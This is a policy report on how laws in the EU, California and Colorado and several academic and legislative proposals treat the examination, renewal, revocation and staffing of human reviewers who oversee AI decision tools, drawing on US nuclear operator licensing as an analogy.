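# Licensing human overseers of high-stakes AI systems: examination, recertification, revocation and reserve staffing

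## What human overseers do and what the law now asks of them

Human overseers of an AI system watch it while it runs, check its output, and stop or correct it when it goes wrong. Since 2024 the European Union and several American states have required such oversight for systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Most of these laws also require overseers to be competent or trained, but none of the laws described below requires an examination in overseeing AI, sets a date for renewing a qualification, or provides a procedure for revoking one. Proposals to license overseers aim to add these requirements.

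Colorado's regulators included a typical hiring case in their rules. A manager reads candidates' work samples, interviews each of them, and also looks at an AI tool's score for each one. In a variant of the case, the manager hires the top name on a ranked list and looks at nothing else. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, describes both versions. On paper both managers did the same job, approving an AI recommendation that decided whether somebody got work, but only the first was in a position to notice a bad score.

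Both managers are reviewers, meaning people who approve or reject individual AI decisions before they take effect. Monitors watch a system's output over time and have the power to switch it off. Someone who monitors the same hiring tool for a month may never approve a candidate, but may be the only person to see that it has started marking down everyone over fifty. This report uses "overseer" for both reviewers and monitors, and "deployer" for the organisation that uses the system and assigns people to oversee it. An auditor who visits once a year to examine the deployer's records and controls is checking the company rather than a running system or a pending decision, and the licensing of auditors is a separate subject.

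### Terms

A licence is an authority's permission to do work that would be unlawful without it. A certificate is weaker. It is an examining body's statement that a person met a standard, and employers can decide whether that matters to them. An endorsement is an entry on a licence that allows its holder to oversee one named system or class of systems. Airline pilots similarly hold a licence and a separate rating for the type of airliner they fly, though flying an aircraft is very different from reviewing loan refusals.

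A reviewer's detection rate is the share of faulty decisions that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound decisions that the reviewer wrongly flags. Suppose a benefits agency's system makes 1,000 decisions in a week and gets 50 of them wrong. A reviewer who flags 40 of the 50 faulty decisions and 95 of the 950 sound ones has a detection rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, but 95 of the reviewer's 135 objections are mistaken. A colleague who approved everything unread would be right 95 per cent of the time and would catch no errors. Raw accuracy is a poor guide to how well someone reviews, and so is a count of objections. An employer needs both rates, and to calculate them it must know which decisions were faulty.

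Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, without adequate checking. Skill decay is the loss of an ability through lack of use. For example, a loan officer who has not assessed an application from scratch for two years may no longer recognise a bad one. A tool that is nearly always right makes both more likely, because the reviewer has few errors to find and little reason to look for them. The overseer's capability "decays precisely when the system is good", as Bauer (2026) observes in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, a formal model of liability for failed oversight.

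### The European Union

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed list of what an overseer should be able to do. Its oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, a class that includes AI used in employment decisions, credit assessment, education and the courts. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current wording, as amended in July 2026. Under paragraph 4, a high-risk system must reach the deployer in such a form that the people overseeing it are able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

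- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely or over-rely on its output, which the article itself names as automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
- intervene in its operation, or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

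Strictly, this list is a design requirement for the product, rather than a set of qualifications for the overseer. A system with a clear display, an accurate manual and a working stop button largely meets this requirement, whoever oversees it. The item on automation bias concerns only staying aware of over-reliance, and a reviewer can be aware of the tendency and still give in to it.

Paragraph 5 adds a two-person check for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people "with the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Police forces and border agencies are the obvious users of such systems, so the exception could remove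 much of the rule's effect.

According to Bauer's summary, Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to competent and trained staff with sufficient authority. It also requires the deployer to give them the necessary support.

None of this is binding yet. The obligations for the sectors listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit, were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. According to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU product legislation listed in Annex I.

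### California

California has two relevant sets of rules, and they use the human reviewer in quite different ways.

The regulations under the state's Consumer Privacy Act apply to automated decision-making from 1 January 2027. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so their reach depends on what counts as a human decision. Taft, Stettinius & Hollister's *Reminder* (2026) quotes the test. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, must review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and must have authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. A business whose reviewer meets all three conditions is not using covered technology, so it need not give consumers the notices, opt-outs and explanations that the regulations otherwise require. A qualifying human appeal process can also excuse a business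 from offering the opt-out.

That gives a business a strong reason to claim that its reviewers are competent. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?*, a survey of American human-review laws, warns of this pattern in weaker bills, where any human glance at a document removes the duty to disclose AI use and "even a cursory review can become an escape clause". California's three conditions are much stricter, but the business itself first judges whether its staff meet them.

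Senate Bill 947, which Governor Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, covers workplace discipline and dismissal and takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to the National Law Review, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system for such a decision. An employer that "primarily relies" on one must direct a human to corroborate the result, and must drop the output if that person cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The statute does not define "primarily relies". Once somebody shows that the employer used an automated system, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on it or that it followed the review and notice rules. The civil penalty is $500 per violation.

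The signed law is somewhat weaker than the earlier bill. The version Khan described in August also covered hiring and promotion, and it required the reviewer to compile independent evidence about the worker. The signed law allows corroboration from the same data that fed the system. A supervisor who checks a productivity score against the keystroke log that produced it will find an arithmetic mistake, but will probably miss that the log was measuring the wrong thing. According to the National Law Review, the law does not require the "human" reviewer to have any training or qualification.

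### Colorado

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* comes closest to describing a competent reviewer. Enacted in May 2026, it replaced the state's 2024 AI law and applies from 1 January 2027 to decisions on employment, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. When an AI output has materially influenced a decision that goes against someone, that person may ask for "meaningful human review". The act defines this as review by an individual whom the deployer designates and who has authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must be trained for the review, consider the available primary evidence, not default to the system's output, and have enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limits and the main factors that produced it.

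This reviewer becomes involved only after a decision has gone against someone and that person has asked for a review, which the deployer owes only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Involving a person from the start does not exempt a deployer from the act, as it can in California. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) notes that the act has no general exception for systems whose every output a human checks. The state's rules go further and presume that a score or ranking influenced the decision once the decision-maker has seen it. To rebut the presumption, a deployer needs evidence about the person who decided. Staney's list of what counts includes independent analysis of substantial information other than the AI output, enough time to do it, authority and subject-matter expertise.

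The act left the details of the review to the Attorney General. The first draft of his rules, published in August and summarised by the law firm Duane Morris, required a reviewer who, where feasible, had not made the original decision and did not work under the person who had. The reviewer's grasp of the subject had to be "commensurate with" the seriousness of the outcome. Training had to cover accurate and objective decision-making, the tool's purpose and limits, the information it considers, and enough of the subject matter to judge whether more evidence was worth looking at. The draft also protected reviewers from retaliation and from steering by upper management. An interim draft in October allowed reviewers from inside or outside the company, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus*.

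Under the August draft, a deployer could consider the "availability of qualified reviewers" when deciding whether a review was commercially reasonable. A deployer that trained too few people could thus have cited the shortage as a reason for not reviewing. The draft limited this excuse by putting the burden of proof on the deployer and presuming review to be reasonable where the harm was a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need. PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* reports that the adopted rules also set out when a company may decline a request.

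The Department of Law adopted the rules on 19 November 2026. On Staney's reading of the adopted text, a deployer has 10 days to confirm a request for review and 45 days to finish it, and AI "may not assist", so the reviewer has to be able to find the error without AI help. As of early December the rules were not yet final. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), the Attorney General must first issue a formal opinion, and the department must then file the rules with the Secretary of State. The rules become final twenty days after publication.

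Enforcement is further off. The AI company xAI has challenged the law in federal court, and the US Department of Justice intervened in the case in April. On 27 April the court entered an order, agreed between the parties, that leaves the statute valid but bars the Attorney General from enforcing it until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to make that request, or until about 17 December, and Moore & Van Allen caution that it may never file. According to Legal 500, the Attorney General may not even investigate violations that occur before the 14 days run out, so he apparently cannot act against a deployer that neglects human review during that period.

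After that, and until 2030, the Attorney General must generally give a company 60 days to cure a violation before suing. His department has also said that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that such a statement is not binding, and asked for a grace period of at least twelve months. Using an untrained reviewer would probably not count as "egregious" on its own.

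### Who tests, against what standard, and how often

Under all of these laws, the deployer chooses the overseer and vouches for the choice, and no outside body examines the person beforehand. A regulator may inspect later, and under Colorado's August draft it would have found a record of the reviewer's identity, authority and training, with the time of each review and a written justification. Such a record documents procedure, which Bauer, who runs a compliance firm and so has a stake in the question, argues is a poor proxy for capability. He also argues that a regulator can verify capability no better than a customer can, and proposes that the provider of the oversight pledge by contract to pay if it fails. But his premise holds only while nobody tests the overseer. An examiner could measure an overseer's detection rate directly by planting known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real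 or test cases.

Some states rely on an existing licence. Khan reports that Washington passed a law this year requiring a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a health-care benefit. A medical licence does not establish that the physician can tell when an algorithm has gone wrong, and Khan lists reviewers' credentials and training among the questions that legislators have yet to settle.

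The standards are all qualitative. The EU text requires "necessary" competence, and Colorado's August draft required understanding "commensurate with" the outcome. Nobody has set a minimum detection rate or a maximum false alarm rate. The closest thing to a performance measure is in Colorado's adopted rules, under which a deployer rebutting the presumption of influence may cite decisions that went against the AI's output. This measure is weak because a reviewer who overruled the system at random would produce many such decisions. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) records a related dispute at the October hearing over whether to judge a review by its independence and quality or by whether it changed the outcome. Judging it by whether the outcome changed would give no credit to a reviewer who correctly upheld sound decisions.

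Neither Article 14 nor Colorado's act sets an interval for repeating the training, and neither did the August draft, according to Duane Morris's summary. Colorado's act requires developers to notify deployers of any update likely to have a material effect on a system's output, and to supply instructions for human review where it applies. Such a notice is an obvious occasion for retraining, but the section that creates it does not require any. Under the act alone, a reviewer trained once in January 2027 could still be reviewing the system's decisions in 2030, several versions later, without further training.

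## Proposals to license the people who approve AI decisions

Writers and legislators have proposed licences for AI work since at least 2019. Most of these proposals would license people such as the engineer who builds a system or the professional who signs off the system as a whole, rather than the reviewer who approves a loan refusal or a dismissal. A few would instead change the conditions in which overseers work. None describes an examination that tests whether a person can find an AI system's mistakes.

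### The AI Architect

The fullest proposal comes from NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur (2023) at University College Dublin. In *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI*, they propose a regulated profession modelled on medicine and law, with the working title "AI Architect". Legislation would require a member of the profession to sign off certain AI systems, and nobody else could give that approval or use the title. The architect would make sure that someone had properly checked the data behind the system, approve its release, and review it whenever it or its setting changed substantially.

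The architect would also sign off on explanations of the system's output. This is meant to guard against altered explanations, such as one that a bank employee invents to cover an improper loan refusal, or one that a company trims to protect its intellectual property. An architect who personally vouched for an explanation would have something to lose by going along with a false or incomplete one.

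A new regulatory body would set the educational requirements, list the tasks reserved to the profession, and bring disciplinary proceedings. The heaviest penalty, usually imposed by a court, is striking a person off the register, which ends their right to practise. Anyone harmed could separately sue the architect for negligence, and the architect's indemnity insurance could pay the damages. Such claims would rest largely on national law. The EU had planned an AI Liability Directive to address the difficulty of proving fault in AI cases, but the Commission dropped it in February 2025 and, according to Bauer, is not preparing a replacement.

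An architect's professional duties would take precedence over duties to the employer, as they do for a solicitor who works inside a company. A firm that sacked an architect for refusing to approve a profitable system could face a claim for wrongful dismissal. An in-house "ethics lead" has no such protection, and the company can abolish the post. But the architect could bring a claim only after losing the job, and an employer could avoid the conflict by hiring someone more agreeable.

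To support its comparison with older professions, the paper surveys regulated occupations in Ireland. It found 229 Irish entries in the European Commission's database of regulated professions and identified 69 whose members must carry indemnity insurance. All 69 fell into three areas of risk: health, safety and rights. AI can harm people in the same three areas, so the paper concludes that a similar profession should be accountable for it.

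The figures are weaker than they look. The table lists 42 branches of medicine separately, from anaesthesiology to trauma surgery. If medicine counts once, the insured share falls from 69 of 229 (30 per cent) to 28 of 188 (15 per cent). Many of the others are accountants, estate agents, letting agents and auctioneers, who appear under "rights" because that category includes property rights. With a category that wide, it is hard to think of an insured occupation that would fall outside all three categories.

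A bigger problem is that the survey started with professions that Ireland already regulates and requires to insure, and then found that their members could do serious harm. It did not sort the other 160 regulated professions by risk or look at dangerous work that Ireland leaves unregulated, so it cannot show that risky work generally becomes an insured profession. It also has no data on whether regulation reduced harm. The paper also cites the long survival of medicine, law and civil engineering as regulated professions, but this is weak evidence of quality because a licence also protects its holders from competition.

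An architect would also do a different job from a reviewer. NiFhaolain and colleagues say that an architect would satisfy the AI Act's requirements for human oversight. Those requirements concern a system in use, but the sign-off the authors describe applies mainly to the system itself and to major changes in it. If a hiring tool scores 10,000 applicants, the architect approves the tool, and someone else still has to decide about each applicant. The authors expect the profession to split into specialties, as medicine did. Reviewing individual decisions could become one, but they do not describe such a specialty.

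Making approvers personally liable could let companies shift blame onto them. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin describes the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. Htin calls the driver a "liability sponge", a person who absorbs the blame for a failure of design. NiFhaolain and colleagues say their scheme would not absolve companies, and an architect with insurance and the power to refuse approval would be in a much better position than the driver was. But a company could still use the architect's signed approval to deflect blame.

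The proposal would first require an architect for every AI system that the state buys, then extend the rule to other sectors. Its results would be judged by comparing projects that led to human-rights breaches with projects that had an architect. This comparison could make the scheme look more effective than it is, since the first companies to hire architects would probably be the more careful ones.

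The proposal leaves most details of the licence to the future regulator. It includes no syllabus, examination or renewal interval, though it would require architects to keep up with the technology. It also has no estimate of how many architects a country would need.

### Licences for the engineers who build AI

The case for licensing developers is older. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) calls it a "regulatory oddity" that states license professions serving the public but not the people who build systems to replace those professions' judgement. It suggests starting with developers of riskier systems, such as facial recognition for the police. *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (2021) argues that a developer who refuses unethical work today can expect the company to find someone else to do it. If every developer held a licence tied to the same code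 of conduct, that person would have to refuse too.

*Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma, 2023), an article for the legal website Lawfare, proposes that federal or state legislation require engineers to hold a licence to build AI. A body made up of AI engineers would set the entry requirements and write codes of conduct and technical guidelines. Professional boards would hear complaints from colleagues and the public, for example about an engineer who never audited the training data for bias. The boards could impose probation or a fine, or suspend or revoke the licence.

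Engineers would also face malpractice suits, but courts would ask whether they had followed the profession's accepted practice rather than infer carelessness from a bad result. Sharma expects employers to pay for the insurance, as hospitals do for their doctors. Sharma favours licensing engineers mainly because they understand the systems and can act before harm occurs. An engineer who risked losing a licence could also cite the rules when refusing an unsafe deadline.

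Sharma answers the objection that AI has no settled standards to enforce by arguing that professions usually begin with crude rules against the worst practices and refine them later. Medicine did develop this way, but software is a closer comparison, and its record with licensing is discouraging. Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998, according to *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (2022). The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists, opposed the licence as premature and unlikely to improve software. Other states showed little interest, and Texas allowed generous exemptions and enforced the rule weakly.

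NiFhaolain and colleagues report that every Canadian province and territory reserves the title "software engineer", but each regulates the work differently, and the national engineering body has found the work hard to regulate because it overlaps with ordinary software development. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2024) discussed a longer version of Sharma's argument in *Licensing AI Engineers*. He saw the appeal of the idea but doubted that it was feasible.

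Sharma lets the licensing body decide whether candidates would sit an examination, whether the licence would expire, and what counts as "building AI". A manager who only uses the finished hiring tool would presumably not need a licence.

### The AI driver's licence

A proposal published online for an "AI driver's licence" would require users to get a licence before using any system the EU classes as high-risk, and would require the company giving access to check for it. Users and companies that broke the rule would face penalties. An international standards body such as ISO would write the requirements, independent organisations would issue the licences, and governments would audit the issuers.

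The high-risk class includes hiring and credit tools, so this licence would apply to ordinary reviewers, unlike the architect's and the engineer's. But its proposers are mainly concerned with misuse, and they propose only light training. They estimate that studying safe and ethical use and taking an examination, probably online, would take five to twelve hours in total. One licence would cover every high-risk system, because they expect separate classes to become outdated quickly. The same short course would therefore qualify someone to use a hiring tool and a system that assists a court.

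The proposers prefer a permanent licence but concede that the speed of change may justify an expiry date. They would also skip background checks to save time and money. They expect the cheapest and most convenient issuers to attract the most candidates, which they consider an advantage. This competition could easily lower standards, since an issuer that failed many candidates would lose business to one that failed few. The comparison with driving is also inexact. A driving examiner sits in the car and watches the candidate handle traffic, whereas a course on responsible use does not have to show the candidate a faulty decision.

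### Laux's institutionalised distrust

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, starts from the evidence that overseers often fail, because they lack either the skill or the right incentives. His remedy applies an idea from democratic theory to AI oversight, chiefly in public bodies. Democracies limit terms of office and let courts review official decisions because officials may be incompetent or corrupt, and citizens can trust the system more as a result.

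He distinguishes two kinds of overseer. A first-degree overseer can influence the original decision, like a doctor who chooses a treatment after seeing an AI recommendation. A second-degree overseer can only correct it afterwards, through an audit or an appeal. Colorado's hiring manager is a first-degree overseer, and the reviewer a rejected applicant asks for is a second-degree one. Their training should also differ, because the doctor needs to know medicine and how to work with the system, while an auditor of the same system may need statistics to detect bias in its recommendations.

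The first of Laux's six principles, justification, requires an institution to show that its form of oversight works. Laux favours Ben Green's earlier suggestion that public bodies should produce experimental evidence of how people and the algorithm perform together. This is close to an examination, but it tests the arrangement rather than the individual, so a benefits office could pass with its best reviewer and then hire a worse one.

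The second principle, periodical mandates, is to rotate external auditors so that none of them depends on repeat business from the company under audit. Laux concedes that a newly rotated auditor knows the system less well. The third is collective decision-making. A jury is harder to corrupt than a single juror, and individual biases may cancel out in a group. Laux suggests reading the AI Act's two-person check on biometric matches as an application of this principle. The benefit shrinks if both people see the same score and trust it equally, because they will tend to miss the same errors.

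The remaining principles are limits on each institution's powers, accountability that courts can enforce, and transparency. Laux notes that the draft AI Act did not say which qualifications overseers need, "let alone certifications", but he does not propose a licence. His safeguards could be combined with a licence and would also be useful for examiners, since an examiner paid by deployers has much the same incentive problem as the auditor.

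### California's infrastructure bills

California State Senator Jerry McNerney tried to require human approval of AI actions in critical infrastructure. His Senate Bill 833 covered state agencies that use AI to run or control access to infrastructure such as energy, water and transport systems. The text on CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025) page would have required a human to monitor the system in real time and approve any plan or action before the system carried it out. Each agency would have had to designate at least one employee as "oversight personnel", and the Department of Technology would have had to develop annual training for these employees.

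The training duty applied only to the employee who administered the oversight arrangements, and the bill did not require that employee to approve the system's actions. If oversight personnel decided that approval in advance was "substantially disruptive", the agency would check the system's actions periodically instead. The bill required no examination and included no procedure for removing someone who did the job badly.

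The bill would still have been fairly expensive. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations reported in *SB 833* (2025) that the Department of Technology expected to need $1.8 million in the first year and $1.5 million a year after that. The money would pay for record-keeping, training, certification and "on-going reaccreditation", so officials evidently expected some kind of renewable certificate even though the bill mentioned only training. The Office of Emergency Services put its own first-year costs at $4.6 million. The committee thought the total across all agencies could reach tens of millions of dollars a year.

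The California Senate passed SB 833 by 37–0 in June 2025, and nobody voted against it in its first Assembly committee, according to LegiScan's *CA SB833* (2025). The Appropriations Committee then postponed its hearing on the bill, and held the bill back on 13 August 2026.

By then McNerney had tried again with a bill limited to electricity and gas utilities. As introduced in February 2026, Senate Bill 1011 came closer than any other proposal here to a licence for approving AI decisions. It required a person to approve every output of a high-risk system. If the output amounted to an engineering decision, such as changing the configuration of a gas pipeline, that person had to be a licensed engineer. Because this was the existing engineering licence, the engineers, like Washington's physicians, would have proved that they knew their subject but not that they could tell when the software was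 wrong. The bill also required utilities to give unions and affected workers 180 days' notice before introducing a system that materially affected staffing levels. A utility had to exhaust alternatives such as redeployment before deploying a high-risk system that led to layoffs of engineering or technical staff.

Utilities objected to the bill's scope. The Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications, in *SB 1011* (2026), agreed that the wording would cover automatic reclosers, which cut the power when they detect a fault on a line and restore it if the fault clears. It would also cover valves that shut off gas in an earthquake. These devices are useful because they act before a person could approve the action. A licensing law that requires approval of every output would have the same problem wherever a system has to react within seconds.

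McNerney rewrote the bill in May. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1011* (2026) page, the new version required the state's Public Utilities Commission to set standards by January 2028 and required utilities to keep enough staff "to support meaningful human review". No other proposal here addresses understaffing as directly. An earlier draft also listed conditions for reviewers, including relevant expertise, enough time and information, and authority to reject an output without being punished for it, but the May amendments appear to have deleted that list. McNerney moved the bill to the inactive file on 28 May.

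McNerney had more success with Senate Bill 813, which creates a framework for independent assessment of AI systems. Governor Newsom signed it, according to McNerney's office (*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). California has no law on examining the people who oversee these systems.

### Demonstrated ability and private certificates

*The oversight paradox*, an article published by the World Economic Forum in July 2026, discusses how overseers lose their skills. It recommends that lawmakers require "a demonstrated ability to override the system" and that employers give staff regular practice without AI, much as pilots practise flying without the autopilot. It does not specify an examiner, a pass mark, or what should happen to an overseer who fails.

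Without those details, "demonstrated" could mean very little. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts two ways of checking whether a deployer complies with the AI Act. One is a checklist, with items such as adequate training for the overseer and a stop button. The other is to measure whether the oversight works in practice. A reviewer who presses the override button when asked has demonstrated an ability to override, but knowing when to press it is harder.

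The article closes with a stricter test, which is whether the overseer could still do the job without the AI. This is a sensible way to detect lost skills, but it would not show whether someone can review well. A loan officer may assess applications competently alone but still approve the system's mistakes at the end of a long day.

Htin would use negligence law instead of a licence. Courts would treat a deployer as negligent if it had not prepared its staff for the system's failures. A hospital, for example, would have to run simulations in which its diagnostic AI gives wrong answers. Htin compares this to American railway rules that require training on the limits of automated train control, though train controls fail more predictably than diagnostic models do. This approach needs no new licensing body and keeps responsibility with the employer. But a court examines the training only after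 someone is hurt and sues, and until then the deployer judges its own preparation.

Private firms already sell "human in the loop" certificates, but none of the laws described above requires one, and a regulator need not accept one as proof of competence. Their value rests on the sellers' claims about what the courses teach and how strict the tests are. A seller could make its claims much easier to judge by publishing how many seeded errors its graduates catch, compared with people who never took the course.

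The table compares the proposals on four parts of a licensing scheme.

| Proposal | Who it covers | Examination | Renewal | Revocation | Staffing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Architect | Professionals who sign off AI systems | Left to a new regulator | Duty to keep up to date, with no interval | Striking off, usually by a court | Not addressed |
| Engineering licence | Engineers who build AI | Left to the licensing body | Left to the licensing body | Suspension or revocation by a professional board | Not addressed |
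| AI driver's licence | Users of high-risk systems | Test, with 5–12 hours for study and test together | Preferably permanent, perhaps with an expiry date | Penalties for unlicensed use | Not addressed |
| Institutionalised distrust | Overseers, mainly in public bodies | Experiments on the oversight arrangement | Rotation of external auditors | No licence to revoke | Group decisions, with no numbers |
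| California SB 833 | Designated employees of state agencies | None | Annual training | None | At least one employee per agency |
| California SB 1011, as introduced | Licensed engineers, for engineering decisions | Existing engineering licence | Existing engineering licence | Existing engineering licence | Notice of effects on staffing, and limits on layoffs, but no minimum number of reviewers |
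| California SB 1011, as amended in May 2026 | Utility staff who review AI | Left to the commission | Left to the commission | None for individuals | Enough staff for meaningful review |
| Demonstrated ability to override | Overseers generally | Required, but with no method | Regular practice without AI | Not addressed | Not addressed |

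## Who needs a licence, what it covers and who issues it

Whoever drafts a licence for AI overseers has to decide who needs one, whether it covers a whole occupation or only one system or workplace, and who grants it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long answered these questions for the people who run reactors. It changed some of its answers in its Part 53 rule, which took effect on 29 April 2026, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' briefing *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). The NRC (2026) received 915 comments on the rule, and many of the disputes in its published replies would also arise in drafting an AI licence, although a reactor is only an analogy for a system that scores job applicants or benefit claims.

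### Which roles need a licence

Overseeing an AI system can involve several different jobs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into at least three layers and illustrates them with a hospital. A radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on one patient is doing real-time oversight. A system designer who watches for declining accuracy over many scans, and eventually retrains the model, is doing systemic oversight. A compliance officer who uses patient reports to order retraining is doing compliance oversight. The paper lists who is qualified to do this work among the open questions.

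A single licence would not suit all three. The radiologist has to recognise a bleed that the software missed, while the designer needs statistics and may never look at a scan. The case for a licence is clearest in real-time oversight, because a reviewer's mistake can affect a patient or an applicant within minutes and the decision may get no further review.

Under American nuclear law, whether someone needs a licence depends on what they do. The Atomic Energy Act defines an operator as anyone who manipulates the controls of a reactor, and the NRC must license that person. Maintenance technicians and the auxiliary operators who run other equipment also need training, but not a licence, and the NRC does not approve their training programmes in advance. An AI law could similarly require a licence for anyone who approves or rejects a system's decisions, or who is responsible for stopping it.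 Employers could not then avoid the requirement by changing a job title.

A licence requirement defined by the act alone, however, would cover a shop assistant who accepts a discount that an AI tool suggests, so the law would need a second condition about the stakes. Colorado's list of covered decisions could set the boundary, but it is probably too wide for a first attempt. A state could start with decisions that take away something a person already has, such as a benefit or a job.

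At nuclear plants, senior operators may direct the work of other licensed operators. One commenter asked the NRC why an ordinary operator could not oversee fuel handling at certain plants. The agency replied that it expects senior operators, but not ordinary operators, to be tested on fuel handling. A licence for AI reviewers could likewise permit only the work on which the holder has passed an examination.

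A team leader who tells ten reviewers to clear 200 cases each by noon affects more decisions than any one of them, without approving any. If only reviewers needed licences, the rules would miss the person with the most influence over their work. A senior licence for anyone who directs reviewers would cover team leaders too. Its examination could test whether candidates know how long a sound review takes and when to stop the queue.

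### California's register of auditors

In September 2026 California Governor Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reported. Auditors have a different role from overseers because they do not decide individual cases, such as whether someone keeps their housing benefit.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes an early version of the bill, with enrolment in the registry through the state's Government Operations Agency and minimum standards for audits required by state law. A machine-generated summary of the March 2026 text, in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, adds a ban on conflicts of interest and has the agency handle reports of misconduct. Legislators may have changed these details before the bill passed.

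A registry like this is useful mainly because it shows who is in the trade and gives people somewhere to complain. Enrolling does not prove that an auditor can find a fault. The rule on conflicts of interest would also need rewriting for reviewers. An auditor can be independent of the company under audit, but most reviewers are employed by the deployer and need protection against pressure from it.

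### An occupation, a class of systems or one workplace

A licence can cover an occupation, a class of systems such as hiring tools, or a single installation. A doctor's licence covers an occupation, as the proposed AI Architect's would. An American reactor operator's licence is the narrowest kind, covering only the reactors named in it.

Some commenters asked the NRC to loosen this requirement by licensing operators for a reactor design and by providing for one control centre to run several remote plants. The NRC refused to license operators for a design because two companies with the same reactor may have different procedures, reporting lines, training and operating limits in their plant licences. But it did amend the rule to make clear that one operator's licence can cover several reactors, even on different sites, if the reactors are comparable and the operator's employer holds the plant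 licences for all of them.

The argument applies to AI at least as well as to reactors. Suppose two cities buy the same fraud-detection model. One suspends a benefit as soon as the score passes a threshold, while the other writes to the claimant first. In one city, the tax records fed to the model arrive three months late, so reviewers have learned that a sudden drop in declared income usually means a late record. A reviewer who moves to the other city knows the model but not the new city's data, and may keep dismissing income-drop alerts that are now genuine.

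A licence limited to one workplace ties people to their employer. A reviewer who resigns rather than approve bad suspensions would lose both the job and the licence. Agencies would also find it harder to borrow reviewers from each other in an emergency. The NRC reduces this problem a little by allowing the initial examination to be waived for people with recent experience at a comparable plant.

A two-part licence would be a reasonable compromise. The first part would be portable and cover the skills most reviewing requires, such as weighing evidence, estimating how often a system errs and resisting automation bias. The second part, an endorsement, would allow the holder to review one named system at one deployer. The endorsement would be narrower than a pilot's type rating, which is not tied to one airline's aircraft.

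How much to put in the portable and local parts of the licence depends on how well reviewing skill transfers between systems. An examiner could test this by giving reviewers from one agency cases from another agency's system, with errors deliberately planted in them. If the reviewers caught nearly as many errors as the local staff did, a separate endorsement for every deployer would add cost for little gain. If they caught far fewer, most of the examination would have to be local, because the portable part would prove very little by itself.

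If a licence is limited to one system, the recertification rules also need to cover what happens when the supplier updates the model.

### Reactors that do not rely on their operators

Part 53 lets a plant use a lighter form of operator licence if its design keeps people safe without any help from operators. It calls such a plant a "self-reliant-mitigation facility". The other class consists of "interaction-dependent-mitigation" facilities, and eCFR's *§ 53.760 Operator licensing* confirms that the individual licensing rules apply to those. (The eCFR is the US government's online edition of federal regulations.)

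The NRC decides whether a plant is self-reliant when it approves the plant's own licence. To qualify, the design must meet all five conditions in eCFR's *§ 53.800 Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*. In these conditions, a "credited" human action is one that the safety analysis assumes someone will perform.

- The plant must meet its safety limits without any credited human action to control an accident.
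- A systematic assessment of risk must show that it would also do so in each of the events analysed.
- A breakdown of the plant's functions must show that those needed for safety do not rely on credited human action.
- The features that respond to an accident must keep working despite any credible human error, whether someone does the wrong thing or fails to act. They must also not credibly need a person to take over if equipment breaks.
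- The plant's layers of backup protection must be adequate without any important human action.

The fourth condition requires more than a plant that can run by itself. A plant could run unattended for a year and still fail the condition if an operator could disable the emergency cooling by closing the wrong valve. Designers can meet it with inherent characteristics, such as a core whose reaction slows as it heats up, or with engineered protection against human failures.

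One commenter wanted to add "digital software/controls" to those two routes. The NRC declined because this would not meet the rule's intent of securing "highly robust mechanisms" against human error. The agency did reword the fifth condition after a commenter pointed out that the draft seemed to require every layer of protection to work without people. The new wording allowed operators to contribute to some of the layers.

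People who work the controls at a self-reliant plant are "generally licensed reactor operators". eCFR's *§ 53.810 Generally licensed reactor operators* itself licenses everyone who holds such a job and observes its restrictions, so they do not apply to the NRC for a licence. The licence is valid only for the plant or plants where the person works, and under eCFR's *§ 53.820 Cessation of individual applicability* it ends when the person leaves the job. The plant sends the NRC a list of names once a year.

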